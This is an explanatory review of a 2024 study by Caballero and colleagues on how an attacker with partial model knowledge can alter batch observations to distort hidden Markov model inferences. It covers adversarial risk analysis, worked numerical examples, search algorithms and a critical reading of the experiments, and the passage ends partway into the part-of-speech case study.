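# Steering hidden Markov models with altered data: work from David Ríos Insua's research circle

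## Hidden Markov models, adversarial risk analysis and the people involved

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a statistical model of a process that nobody can observe directly. The process moves through a sequence of hidden states, each state produces an observation at random, and an analyst infers the states from the observations. HMMs are best known for their use in speech recognition, but biologists, network-security teams and spam-filter designers also use them.

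In *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data*, Caballero, Camacho and colleagues (2024) examine which entries an attacker should try to alter in a complete record of observations. The attacker knows that the party analysing the record uses an HMM but is unsure of the model's exact parameters. In the computer experiments, one well-chosen alteration was sometimes enough to reverse the conclusion about a hidden state. Most possible alterations did not have this effect, however, and in longer records the attacker needed approximate search methods to find those that did.

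### The model and its three inferences

An HMM has a finite set of states, a finite set of possible observations, and three sets of probabilities. The initial probability $\pi_i$ is the chance that the process starts in state $i$. The transition matrix $A$ has entries $a_{ij}$, the chance that a process now in state $i$ will be in state $j$ at the next step. The emission matrix $B$ has entries $b_{ik}$, the chance that state $i$ produces observation $k$. The next state depends only on the current one (the Markov property), and each observation depends only on the state at that moment.

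A common illustration, which also appears in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013), is estimating past daily temperatures from a record of something else. Suppose the record is an ice-cream stall's sales. Each day was either hot or cold, and the owner wrote down only whether sales were high or low. Hot and cold are equally likely on the first day, the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8, and sales are high with probability 0.9 on a hot day and 0.2 on a cold one. The entries for three days are high, low, high.

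The analyst has batch data, meaning a complete sequence of observations to examine all at once rather than as it arrives. Filtering means finding the probability of each state at the last time step, given all the observations (how likely is it that day three was hot?). Smoothing means finding the same probabilities for an earlier time step (how likely is it that day two was hot?). Decoding means finding the single most probable sequence of hidden states.

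In principle one could list every possible sequence of states and add up probabilities. With 30 states and 30 time steps there are about $2 \times 10^{44}$ sequences, so the standard algorithms instead carry one number per state from each step to the next. The forward algorithm computes $\alpha_{t,i}$, the joint probability of the observations up to time $t$ and of being in state $i$ at that time:

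$$\alpha_{1,i} = \pi_i\, b_{i,x_1}, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = b_{i,x_t} \sum_j \alpha_{t-1,j}\, a_{ji}$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation at time $t$. For the ice-cream stall, the forward values are 0.45 for hot and 0.10 for cold on day one, and 0.0518 and 0.0233 on day three. Dividing the day-three values by their sum solves the filtering problem, giving a 69% probability that day three was hot.

Smoothing also needs the evidence that came later. The backward algorithm starts at the final time step $T$ and computes $\beta_{t,i}$, the probability of all observations after time $t$ if the state at $t$ was $i$:

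$$\beta_{T,i} = 1, \qquad \beta_{t,i} = \sum_j a_{ij}\, b_{j,x_{t+1}}\, \beta_{t+1,j}$$

The smoothed probability combines the two:

$$P(Q_t = i \mid x_1, \dots, x_T) = \frac{\alpha_{t,i}\,\beta_{t,i}}{\sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\,\beta_{t,j}}$$

where $Q_t$ is the hidden state at time $t$. For day two this gives a 38% chance of heat. The first two entries alone would have given 22%; the high sales on day three raise the figure because the weather tends to persist.

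For decoding, the Viterbi algorithm runs the forward recursion with a maximum in place of the sum:

$$\delta_{1,i} = \pi_i\, b_{i,x_1}, \qquad \delta_{t,i} = b_{i,x_t} \max_j \delta_{t-1,j}\, a_{ji}$$

At each step it also stores which previous state $j$ gave the maximum. The analyst picks the state with the largest $\delta$ at the end and follows the stored choices back to the beginning. In the example the result is hot, hot, hot, even though smoothing gives day two a higher probability of being cold than hot. This happens because the probability of a cold second day is spread over several sequences, none of which is more likely than three hot days. An alteration that misleads an analyst who is smoothing may therefore have no effect on one who is decoding, and vice versa.

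Changing the third entry from high to low reduces the probability that day two was hot from 38% to 9%. The decoded sequence becomes hot, cold, cold, even though the owner's entry for day two is unchanged. The recursions carry the influence of each observation along the whole chain, so an attacker can change a conclusion about one day by altering the record of another.

### Adversarial risk analysis

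To choose an alteration, the attacker has to predict what the decision maker will conclude from the altered record. The usual tool for reasoning about an opponent is game theory, in which an analyst solves both players' problems together to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing only their own. This usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the other's aims and beliefs, knows that the other knows, and so on. John Harsanyi's theory of games with incomplete information loosens this assumption by giving each player a private "type", but it still assumes that the players share one probability distribution over the types and that everyone knows it.

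Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a Bayesian method that advises one party to a conflict and treats the opponent's choices as uncertain quantities. If $u(d,a)$ is the expected utility to the supported player of choosing $d$ when the opponent does $a$, and $p(a)$ is the supported player's probability that the opponent will do $a$, the recommended choice is

$$d^* = \arg\max_d \sum_a u(d,a)\, p(a)$$

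Most of the work is in estimating $p(a)$. The analyst places probability distributions on the opponent's unknown aims and beliefs, draws one set at random, and works out which action would be best for an opponent with those aims and beliefs. After many draws, the analyst takes the share in which each action was best as its probability.

Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, explain the method with a sealed-bid auction for a rare book. Daphne wants to outbid Apollo. She believes he thinks she does not bid strategically, and she works out from her model of his reasoning that he will bid 90% of what the book is worth to him. She does not know that value, but thinks it lies between $140 and $200 and is most likely near $170, so she expects him to bid between $126 and $180, most likely near $153. If the book is worth $175 to her, she maximises her expected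 profit by bidding about $156. (The overview gives $161.67, but that figure does not maximise its own expression for expected profit.) The method does not require Daphne and Apollo to agree on anything, or Apollo to know what she believes.

The founders of ARA argue for using it in security because opponents there hide the information that game theory assumes is common knowledge. Slides by Ríos, Ríos Insua and Banks (2009) for *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* put that assumption first in a list of objections to game theory, which also includes the shared prior and the problem of choosing among several equilibria. Banks and colleagues add that equilibrium analysis tends to recommend expensive protection because it assumes an opponent who will do as much damage as possible. They write that "None of these criticisms is a sockdologer argument", meaning a decisive one,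 and grant that game theorists have worked hard on the weaknesses.

Without the assumption of common knowledge, the answer depends on beliefs that somebody has to supply. If Daphne had thought that Apollo would bid the book's full value to him, her best bid by the same calculation would have been about $163. Eliciting such beliefs is laborious, and predicting the opponent may require the analyst to model how the opponent models the supported player, and so on. Banks and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the information runs out and using a deliberately uninformative distribution there. They acknowledge that Harsanyi, Roger Myerson and others criticised the Bayesian approach to games on which ARA builds, but reply that ARA, unlike earlier versions of that approach, offers a formal procedure for arriving at the probabilities.

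Banks and colleagues show that when one player moves first and the other sees the move before responding, ARA and Harsanyi's approach lead to the same recommended action for the first mover. ARA's contribution in that case is a way to build the distribution over types. When the players move simultaneously, the recommended actions can differ.

The attack on HMMs is a sequential problem of this sort, and a fairly simple one. Caballero and colleagues assume that the decision maker runs the standard algorithms and has taken no precautions against tampering, so the attacker does not have to work out how each side anticipates the other. The attacker is still uncertain about the decision maker's $\pi$, $A$ and $B$, and about whether each attempted alteration will take effect.

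### Who did the work

David Ríos Insua is a research professor at the Institute of Mathematical Sciences (ICMAT) in Madrid and, according to ICMAT, holds its AXA-ICMAT Chair in Adversarial Risk Analysis. He, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set out the method in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, and gave counterterrorism and competition between companies as the problems that had prompted it. Their 2015 book of the same name won the 2017 DeGroot Prize of the International Society for Bayesian Analysis.

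Later work moved into machine learning, with Roi Naveiro as a regular co-author. Naveiro, Alberto Redondo, Ríos Insua and Fabrizio Ruggeri applied ARA to classifiers under attack in *Adversarial classification* (2018), and they continued the work with Víctor Gallego in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020).

Ríos Insua is not an author of the HMM paper. Its authors are William Caballero of the United States Air Force Academy, José Manuel Camacho of ICMAT, Tahir Ekin of Texas State University, and Naveiro, now at CUNEF Universidad in Madrid. All four have written other papers with Ríos Insua, according to the publication list in dblp's *Roi Naveiro*, so the paper comes from his circle. It uses his method, but the claims are the four authors' own. The paper appeared in *Computers & Operations Research*, volume 162 (2024), article 106478. The preprint is dated 19 February 2024, but the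 journal had accepted the paper by then, since Naveiro's CV (2023) already lists it with a 2023 identifier.

Ríos Insua has set out his view of adversaries in machine learning in several joint papers. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) start from the assumption that the data a system meets in use come from the same distribution as the data it learned from. An opponent who adapts to the system breaks that assumption. Fraudsters, for example, may learn that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to several small ones. In the paper's test of a standard spam filter, when a spammer added one word typical of legitimate mail to each message, the filter's accuracy fell from 89% to 76% and the share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50%. Ríos Insua and his co-authors conclude that algorithms in such settings should account for possible adversaries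 from the start.

They also argue that most research on attacks and defences, which had used game theory, assumed common knowledge too readily. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the system is, in their words, "almost never the case in actual scenarios, except perhaps for insiders". They consider partial knowledge the most common situation in security, and Caballero and colleagues give their attacker this kind of knowledge. Ríos Insua's position has changed little since. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) object that the usual defences are designed for one worst-case attack, without accounting for uncertainty about what the attacker will do. They want defenders to state their assumptions about the attacker openly, as a probability distribution.

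### Earlier attacks on models of sequences

Most research on deceiving machine-learning systems has dealt with classification and computer vision, where each input is processed separately. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) is an early study of attacks on data that arrive in order. A linear autoregressive model forecasts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of recent values, then uses its own forecasts as inputs to predict further ahead. The attacker can make limited changes to the initial values to move the forecasts towards a chosen target. The paper gives a tractable way to compute the best attack, which outperformed random and greedy attacks on artificial and real series. However, it assumes the attacker knows the forecaster's model exactly, which removes the uncertainty that makes ARA necessary.

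Caballero and colleagues fairly call HMMs "understudied" from this point of view, but some related work already existed. *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems* (2020) gives algorithms that reconstruct an HMM's transition and emission probabilities, and the observations themselves, from the sequence of state probabilities that a filter computes. One intended use is calibrating an autonomous adversary's sensors from a distance. The algorithms don't alter any data, but they would help an attacker who wanted to, because they recover the parameters that the attacker in the 2024 paper has to guess.

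## The attacker's decision problem

Caballero and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses the attack that maximises expected utility. The attacker either has broken into the decision maker's information system or controls the data that enter it, and so sees the complete true record before acting. For each time step, the attacker either leaves the observation alone or tries to replace it with another symbol. The decision maker then analyses the resulting record.

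### Alterations, beliefs and utility

Let $x_t$ be the true observation at time $t$, and let $z_{t,k}$ equal 1 if the attacker tries to place symbol $k$ there and 0 otherwise. Exactly one symbol is chosen at each time, and choosing $k = x_t$ means leaving the observation alone. A second variable, $\rho_{t,k}$, equals 1 if the attempt takes effect. This happens with attack-success probability $\lambda_k$, which may differ between symbols but not between time steps. If the attempt fails, the true observation stays. The decision maker therefore sees

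$$y_t = \sum_k z_{t,k}\left[\rho_{t,k}\,k + (1-\rho_{t,k})\,x_t\right]$$

The attacker knows the model only partly (a grey-box attacker) and uses Dirichlet distributions to describe the uncertainty about $\pi$, $A$ and $B$. A draw from a Dirichlet distribution is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to one, so it can serve as $\pi$ or a row of $A$ or $B$. The sum of the distribution's parameters, its precision, is higher when the attacker is more certain. If the attacker's best guess for an entry is 0.7, a precision of 100 gives a standard deviation of about 0.046, and a precision of 10,000 gives about 0.0046.

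The attacker chooses $z$ to solve

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}\left[w_1 f_1 - w_2 f_2(z)\right], \qquad f_2(z) = \sum_t \sum_{k \neq x_t} z_{t,k}$$

$f_1$ is the gain from the distorted inference, $f_2$ is the number of attempted alterations, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ express how much the attacker cares about each. The expectation is over whether each attempt succeeds and over the attacker's beliefs about the model. Only the ratio $w_1/w_2$ affects which attack is best.

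The linear cost represents the risk of discovery. Every attempt has the same cost, whether or not it succeeds and whichever symbol the attacker inserts. Caballero and colleagues mention that higher-order polynomials could replace the linear function where costs are not constant.

### Attracting or repelling a state

In state attraction the attacker wants the decision maker to be more confident that the process was in state $i'$ at time $t'$. In state repulsion the attacker wants less confidence, as a target evading detection would if the hidden state were its own position. The gain is the filtered or smoothed probability of that state, with a plus or minus sign:

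$$f_1 = \pm\, P(Q_{t'} = i' \mid y_1, \dots, y_T)$$

Caballero and colleagues test their attacks first on a small model with three states and six symbols:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.85&0.05&0.10\\0.05&0.90&0.05\\0.50&0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \pi=(0.5,\;0.3,\;0.2)$$

The entries of $B$, the probabilities that each state emits each symbol, are:

| Symbol | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
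| 1 | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.299 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The true observations are 5, 4, 6, 4, 5, and the attacker wants the decision maker to believe that the process was in state 1 at time 3. The figures below are calculated from the paper's parameters, and the paper does not report them. The calculations assume that the parameters are known, which keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

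| Probability at time 3 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True record (5, 4, 6, 4, 5) | 0.0002 | 0.946 | 0.054 |
| Third observation changed to 1 | 0.824 | 0.036 | 0.139 |

Altering one observation reverses the conclusion because of two entries in $B$. The other four observations favour state 2 over state 1 by about 31 to 1. The true third observation, symbol 6, multiplies those odds by 200, because state 2 emits it with probability 0.2 and state 1 with probability 0.001. If the attacker replaces it with symbol 1, the third observation favours state 1 by a factor of 699, because state 1 emits that symbol with probability 0.699 and state 2 with probability 0.001. State 1 is then ahead by about 23 to 1.

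If an attack succeeds with probability 0.95, its expected gain is $0.95 \times 0.824 + 0.05 \times 0.0002 \approx 0.78$. The attacker gains almost nothing by leaving the data unchanged, so altering it is worthwhile once $w_1/w_2$ exceeds about 1.3. If attempts succeed only 75% of the time, the threshold rises to about 1.6.

Changing the fourth observation to 1 as well would raise the probability of state 1 to 0.96 if both attempts succeeded, but it adds only about 0.12 to the expected gain, much less than the first alteration. The attacker should make this second change only when $w_1/w_2$ exceeds about 8.

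The same example shows a weakness in the cost function. Caballero and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to keep the data plausible, but the function only counts alterations. Under the decision maker's model, the true record has a probability of about 0.00040, the record with one alteration 0.00005, and the record with two alterations 0.00025. A decision maker who checked for improbable records would therefore have less reason to suspect two alterations than one, although the cost function penalizes two alterations twice as much.

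### Disrupting a whole distribution

An attacker may not care which wrong conclusion the decision maker reaches. Distribution disruption means moving the decision maker's state probabilities as far as possible from what the true data imply. Caballero and colleagues measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $\hat\gamma_i$ is the probability of state $i$ at the chosen time given the true record, and $\gamma_i$ is its probability given the altered one, the gain is

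$$f_1 = \sum_i \hat\gamma_i \log\frac{\hat\gamma_i}{\gamma_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. It grows without limit as a state that is likely given the true data approaches probability zero given the altered data. In the three-state example, changing the third observation from 6 to 1 produces a divergence of about 3.0, using natural logarithms.

The divergence is not symmetric, and the authors note that an attacker could also use it with the two distributions swapped. The same alteration then scores about 7.1, mostly because it makes the decision maker believe in state 1, which the true data had almost ruled out. The swapped version mainly rewards promoting an answer that the true data make very unlikely, rather than discrediting the right answer as the first version does. The attacker could also use another distance, such as the Hellinger distance, which never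 exceeds 1. With any of these measures, the true-data probabilities $\hat\gamma_i$ also depend on the unknown parameters, so the attacker has to recompute them for every set of parameters considered.

### Attracting a path

In path attraction the attacker wants the decision maker to decode a particular sequence of states. The gain is a weighted sum of Viterbi probabilities:

$$f_1 = \sum_t \sum_i c_{t,i}\,\delta_{t,i}$$

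The attacker gives positive weights $c_{t,i}$ to the states it wants at each time, and negative weights to steer the decision maker away from a path. Because $\delta_{t,i}$ shrinks as the sequence gets longer, constant weights give later states very little influence. Where this is a problem, the authors suggest setting each weight to $1/\sum_j \delta_{t,j}$.

This gain is a proxy for the attacker's goal. A large $\delta_{t,i}$ means that some probable path reaches state $i$ at time $t$, but the Viterbi algorithm decodes the path by tracing back from the best final state, and that path may be in a different state at time $t$. Caballero and colleagues concede that maximising the proxy does not guarantee that the algorithm will produce the desired path.

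Their example shows how constant weights can misrank altered records. The true record decodes to 2-2-2-2-2, and the attacker wants 3-1-1-1-3. Changing the observations to 6, 1, 1, 1, 6 produces exactly that sequence. With a constant weight of 1 on each target state, this record scores only 0.10, while 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 scores 0.43 and decodes to 1-1-1-1-3. Starting in state 1 and emitting symbol 1 is so probable that it inflates every later term, which more than makes up for the wrong first state. The suggested normalisation corrects the ranking here, scoring the first record 4.1 and the second 3.7, but it is not guaranteed to work in general.

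The target is also hard to reach because a record decodes to 3-1-1-1-3 only if the attacker changes all five true observations. The chance that all five attempts succeed is 77% when each succeeds with probability 0.95, and 24% when each succeeds with probability 0.75.

In a master's thesis with Caballero on its committee, *Metaheuristics for White-box Path Attraction Attacks in Hidden Markov Models*, Koch (2024) drops the proxy and measures the shift in the decoded states directly, by running the Viterbi algorithm on the altered data. Koch's white-box attacker knows everything about the model, so does not need to average over possible parameters. A grey-box attacker could probably use the same measure, but would have to decode the record once for each simulated set of parameters. The search methods that Caballero and colleagues propose require only that the attacker can compute the utility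 of a simulated outcome.

### Why the best attack is hard to find

The forward, backward and Viterbi algorithms are fast because the observations are fixed before the calculation starts. The attacker has to choose the observations, and the best replacement at one time step depends on the replacements at other steps. Caballero and colleagues write that it is unclear whether or how one could adapt these algorithms to choose the attack and compute the probabilities at the same time.

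The number of candidate records grows exponentially with the length of the record. Six symbols and five observations give $6^5 = 7{,}776$ possible records, including the unaltered one. A text of 30 words drawn from a vocabulary of 300 gives $300^{30}$, or about $2 \times 10^{74}$. An attacker limited to one alteration of that text has only $30 \times 299 = 8{,}970$ options, which a computer can check one by one, but two alterations allow about 39 million.

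Evaluating a single candidate also takes work, because each attempt may succeed or fail and $\pi$, $A$ and $B$ can take a continuum of values. Inserting the average parameters would generally give the wrong average gain, since the gain is a non-linear function of them. In practice, the attacker can instead simulate, repeatedly drawing a possible model and a possible pattern of successes and computing the utility.

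### Three ways to search

The complete version of Monte Carlo enumeration draws many possible models and success patterns from the attacker's beliefs, computes the utility of every candidate attack on each draw, and selects the attack with the highest average. By the law of large numbers, it converges to the best attack as the number of draws increases, provided the set of candidates is finite and the utility has a finite expectation. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019), which Ríos Insua co-wrote, applies the same law to similar problems. If several attacks tie for best, the recommendation may keep switching between them, but the estimate of the best achievable utility still converges.

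Complete enumeration examines every candidate attack, so it is feasible only for small problems. A random-greedy version estimates the value of one random attack, compares it with another, keeps the better one, and stops when it finds no improvement. This version scales to longer records but does not guarantee a good attack.

In ranking and selection, the attacker learns to predict an attack's value from its composition, so each simulation also provides information about untried attacks. In each round, the attacker usually picks the attack with the highest predicted value and occasionally picks one at random, then simulates the outcome and updates the predictor. Caballero and colleagues use a neural network as the predictor. Finding the attack with the highest predicted value is itself a large search problem, which they solve only approximately. They call the method a heuristic and give no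 convergence guarantee. Its success depends on the quality of both the network's predictions and the search.

**Augmented probability simulation.** This method turns the optimisation into a sampling problem. It comes from work by Bielza, Müller and Ríos Insua in the 1990s, which Muller (1998), in *Simulation Based Optimal Design*, reviews. Treat the attack $z$ as if it were random too, and define a joint distribution over attacks, models and success patterns:

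$$g(z, A, B, \pi, \rho) \;\propto\; u(z, A, B, \pi, \rho)\; p(A)\,p(B)\,p(\pi)\,p(\rho)$$

Here $u$ is the attacker's utility before taking the expectation. Summing and integrating out everything except $z$ leaves a distribution proportional to expected utility, so the best attack is the one that appears most often in a long run of samples.

Muller points out that when many options have similar expected utilities, identifying the most frequent one can take too many samples to be practical. The remedy is to use $H$ independent copies of the unknown quantities and multiply their utilities, which makes each attack's frequency proportional to its expected utility raised to the power $H$.

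In the three-state example, suppose $w_1 = 10$, $w_2 = 1$ and the attack-success probability is 0.95. Adding 5 to every utility makes them all positive, as the method requires. The single alteration then has an expected utility of 11.83 and the two-symbol alteration 12.06, so the sampler would produce the better attack only 2% more often. With $H = 100$, it would produce it about seven times as often.

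To draw the samples, the algorithm proposes new values for the unknown parameters and accepts or rejects them according to how the utility changes. It then revisits each position in the record and redraws the replacement symbol, favouring symbols with higher utility. For a 30-word text and a 300-word vocabulary, one pass compares 9,000 options for each of the $H$ copies, instead of $2 \times 10^{74}$ complete records. The algorithm increases $H$ gradually, because starting with a large $H$ could trap it near a mediocre attack. This annealing follows *Optimal Bayesian Design by Inhomogeneous Markov Chain Simulation* (Muller, Sanso and De Iorio, 2003), whose sampler converges to a distribution that identifies the optimal decision.

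Augmented probability simulation also has a convergence guarantee, but it requires more conditions than complete enumeration does. For each fixed $H$, the sampler's long-run distribution must be the intended one, and $H$ must increase on a suitable schedule. Caballero and colleagues also require the utility to be positive and bounded, and suggest rescaling it where necessary. However, rescaling cannot bound the Kullback–Leibler gain, which has no upper limit over the attacker's possible models. Instead of boundedness, Ekin and colleagues require the product of utility and probability to be integrable, a weaker condition that the divergence satisfies under Dirichlet beliefs.

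The guarantee holds in the limit, but a real search stops after a finite time. For long records, Caballero and colleagues also suggest finding the most frequent symbol at each position separately. This requires fewer samples, but it can combine symbols from different good attacks into an attack that is not good.

### What the formulation assumes

In their experiments, Caballero and colleagues set the attacker's beliefs so that the attacker's possible models average to the decision maker's actual model. The formal problem does not require this, and a real attacker might well be wrong on average. The three-state attack depends heavily on state 2 almost never emitting symbol 1. If the true probability were 0.05 instead of 0.001, with the difference taken from symbol 3, the same alteration would leave state 2 the most likely at 65% and raise state 1 to only 30%. Such rare events are hard to estimate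 from limited data. Even when the attacker is right on average, a precision of 100 gives the 0.001 probability a standard deviation of about 0.003, three times its value.

Caballero and colleagues assume that the attacker has only partial knowledge. They argue that an attacker can easily learn what kind of algorithm an organisation uses but will struggle to learn its exact parameters. They add that knowing the parameters perfectly would make the problem deterministic, but this is true only if every attempted alteration is also certain to succeed.

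In what they call initial research, the authors assume an undefended decision maker, which they say fits many HMM applications in use. Some defended models already exist. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) describes one that weights each observation by comparing it with a prediction. Its proofs bound how far a contaminated batch can shift the model's posterior for the observation process, even if the whole batch is contaminated.

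It is less clear whether such weighting would stop a well-chosen alteration. In the three-state example, given the first two observations, symbol 1 has a 12% chance of appearing at time 3, compared with 18% for the true symbol 6. A defender checking against past data would therefore find little wrong. Given the later observations as well, the chance of symbol 1 falls to 2.6%, compared with 20% for symbol 6, so a defender with the whole batch is more likely to notice the alteration.

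Finally, the attacker knows the sets of possible states and symbols. Symbols may be easy to learn, since they appear in the data, but states exist only in the decision maker's model. An attacker who wants to promote state 1 has to know that the model contains it and what the decision maker takes it to mean. This assumption is reasonable in part-of-speech tagging, where the states are grammatical categories that anyone can look up. It is harder to justify when an automatic fitting procedure produced the states. Caballero and colleagues leave uncertain sets of states and symbols to future work, along with attacks on data that the decision maker analyses in real time.

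## Experiments on artificial models and on text

Caballero and colleagues tested their attacks in four blocks of experiments. The first used the three-state model from the worked example, the second and third used larger models with random parameters, and the fourth used a model that tags words with their parts of speech. The first three blocks ran on a computing cluster at ICMAT with 12 machines, each with 64 processor cores. The fourth ran on an ordinary computer with 8 GB of memory.

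### The small model

With only five observations and six symbols, the researchers could use complete Monte Carlo enumeration to compare all 7,776 possible records. They estimated the gain from each record with 10,000 simulations and picked the best attack for a range of values of $w_1/w_2$. They did this for two attackers, one with a Dirichlet precision of 10,000 and an attack-success probability of 0.95, and the other with a precision of 100 and a success probability of 0.75. They then scored the attacks against the decision maker's actual model, so the only remaining uncertainty was whether each attempt would succeed.

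For the first attacker, the best single alteration raised the decision maker's belief in the target state from about 0 to 0.8. In state repulsion, one alteration lowered it from about 0.95 to 0.1. Single alterations were less effective in distribution disruption and path attraction, but the attacker could still get good results without changing the whole record.

Most alterations did little. Caballero and colleagues call effective attacks on few observations "the exception, not the rule". In a calculation with known parameters, changing the third observation to symbol 1 gives state 1 a probability of 82%, while none of the other 24 possible single alterations gives it more than about 3%. State repulsion is easier to achieve. Changing the fourth observation to symbol 1, for example, cuts the probability of state 2 at time 3 from 95% to 44%, mostly by making state 3 more likely.

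Altering many observations blindly gave better median results, but they also varied more. An attacker who replaced all five symbols at random would have only a one-in-five chance of putting symbol 1 at time 3.

The second attacker generally did worse, even when alterations carried almost no penalty. Precision and success probability changed together in this block, so its results don't show which mattered more. But failed attempts must explain much of the difference, because even an attacker who knew the model perfectly would expect the best single alteration to produce a belief of only about 0.62 when the success probability is 0.75, compared with 0.78 when it is 0.95.

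Enumeration took 30 to 55 minutes on the cluster for each value of $w_1/w_2$. A record of ten observations has 7,776 times as many candidates, so the same procedure would take more than five months. The remaining tests therefore did not use complete enumeration.

### Larger random models

The second block used four model sizes, with 10 or 30 states, symbols and observations. Each model's probabilities were drawn uniformly at random. The precision was 10,000 and the success probability was 0.95. The values of $w_1/w_2$ were chosen to represent a cautious attacker who would not want to alter the whole record. Each search method had up to 20 minutes per problem and ran ten times.

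They compared five methods. One was the random-greedy search. Two were versions of ranking and selection, which look for the attack with the highest predicted value. One of these uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a record symbol by symbol, and the other uses simulated annealing, which repeatedly revises a complete record. The last two were versions of augmented probability simulation, an exploratory one that searches widely and a focused one that concentrates sooner on promising attacks.

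The table below gives the results for state attraction at the largest size, with 30 states, 30 symbols and 30 observations. The last column, calculated from the paper's averages and its weight ratio of 20, is 20 times the increase in probability minus the number of attempted alterations, so leaving the data alone scores zero.

| Method | Increase in target state's probability | Share of observations altered | Net gain |
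|---|---|---|---|
| Random-greedy | 0.125 | 83% | −22.4 |
| Ranking and selection, tree search | 0.169 | 77% | −19.8 |
| Augmented probability simulation, exploratory | 0.144 | 58% | −14.6 |
| Ranking and selection, annealing | 0.179 | 33% | −6.2 |
| Augmented probability simulation, focused | 0.136 | 4% | +1.4 |

The focused method had slightly more effect than the random-greedy search while altering about one observation instead of 25. Ranking and selection with annealing had the largest effect but needed about ten alterations. Under the attacker's own weights, four of the five methods produced attacks that were on average worse than doing nothing. The same is true for state repulsion and distribution disruption at this size. Caballero and colleagues write that the focused and annealing methods reached comparable expected utilities in all cases and that the focused method was usually faster.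 The averages for the largest models do not support this, except for path attraction.

Results also depended heavily on the size of the model and the attacker's aim. These are the focused method's average effects, with the average number of altered observations in brackets:

| States, symbols, observations | State attraction | State repulsion | Distribution disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | +0.14 (1.3) | −0.17 (1.1) | 2.14 (1.0) |
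| 10, 10, 30 | +0.01 (0.2) | −0.51 (1.0) | 2.21 (1.0) |
| 10, 30, 10 | +0.64 (3.0) | −0.56 (1.0) | 1.44 (2.0) |
| 30, 10, 10 | +0.12 (1.2) | −0.17 (1.0) | 1.52 (1.0) |

State repulsion in the model with 10 states and 10 symbols provides the best evidence that small alterations can do serious damage. Altering one observation out of 30 lowered the probability of the chosen state by about 0.5. In the same model, state attraction hardly worked. The largest increase from any method was 0.07, which the random-greedy search achieved by altering 69% of the record.

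These comparisons appear to use only one random model per size, so the ten runs show how consistent the search was but not how much the results vary between models. They also cover only four of the eight possible combinations of sizes, so they cannot separate the effect of a longer record from a joint effect of the numbers of states and symbols. For ranking and selection, six settings were tried on the test problems themselves, and only the best one for each problem was reported. An attacker facing a new model would have to repeat this tuning or accept weaker results.

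A more basic limitation is that the authors drew every symbol with equal probability instead of generating the observations from the models. The data therefore have no true sequence of hidden states, so the tests measure how far an attack moves the decision maker's conclusion, but not how often it makes a correct conclusion wrong.

The random models also rarely stay in the same state. With 30 states, the average chance of staying is only 1 in 30, whereas two of the three states in the small model persist with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.90. When states persist, neighbouring observations tend to support the same state and can outweigh a single false one. One alteration may therefore have more influence in these tests than in many real applications.

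### Varying the attacker's knowledge and success rate

The third block fixed the numbers of states, symbols and observations at 20 and varied precision and success probability separately. The focused method's average effects were:

| Precision | Success probability | State attraction | State repulsion | Distribution disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.266 | 0.329 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.247 | 0.330 | 1.36 |
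| 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.133 | 0.266 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.127 | 0.259 | 1.08 |

Lowering the success probability by about a fifth halved the effect of state attraction but reduced that of state repulsion by only about a fifth. The number of alterations probably explains the difference. State repulsion used one alteration in every case, so its effect fell in proportion to the chance of success. State attraction used about three at the higher success probability, and the chance that three attempts all succeed falls from 86% to 42%. The attacker also tried fewer alterations when each was more likely to fail.

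Lower precision made little difference to either objective. This supports the authors' view that an attacker does not need to know the exact parameters, at least when the attacker's beliefs are right on average. They did not test an attacker with systematically wrong beliefs.

In distribution disruption, lower precision reduced the effect by about a third. The reduction was just as large for the random-greedy search, which does the least optimisation, so it is unclear whether vaguer beliefs led to worse attacks or mainly affected the measurement. The later paper *Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians* (Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues, 2024) also found that the quality of the attacker's knowledge affects how well attacks work.

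The paper's description of this block of experiments does not always match its reported results. According to the text, ranking and selection produced the most effective attack in only one of the 16 combinations of objective and uncertainty level. In the reported averages, the annealing version had the largest effect in four of the 12 combinations outside path attraction, though it altered more observations than the focused method in all four.

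### Tagging words in a news text

For the part-of-speech case study, Caballero and colleagues trained an HMM on a public dataset, with its 300 most common words as the observations and 29 tags as the hidden states. They then attacked a 30-word string about the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. They used ranking and selection with annealing, which they considered better suited to a large vocabulary, and ran each search for up to two and a half hours. Longer searches produced better attacks and more consistent results across the ten runs.

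In the most successful attack, the attacker wanted the model to tag the fifth word as a singular proper noun. The search replaced "six" with "u.s.", which raised the probability of that tag by 0.77. The authors suggest that a reader could attribute the change to a typing error or a mistake in preparing the text.

The other results are much weaker. The table below gives the paper's figures, plus a last column calculated for comparison. For distribution disruption, the effect is the divergence between the two distributions. For path attraction, it is the share of tags that differ from the attacker's target, so a lower value is better for the attacker.

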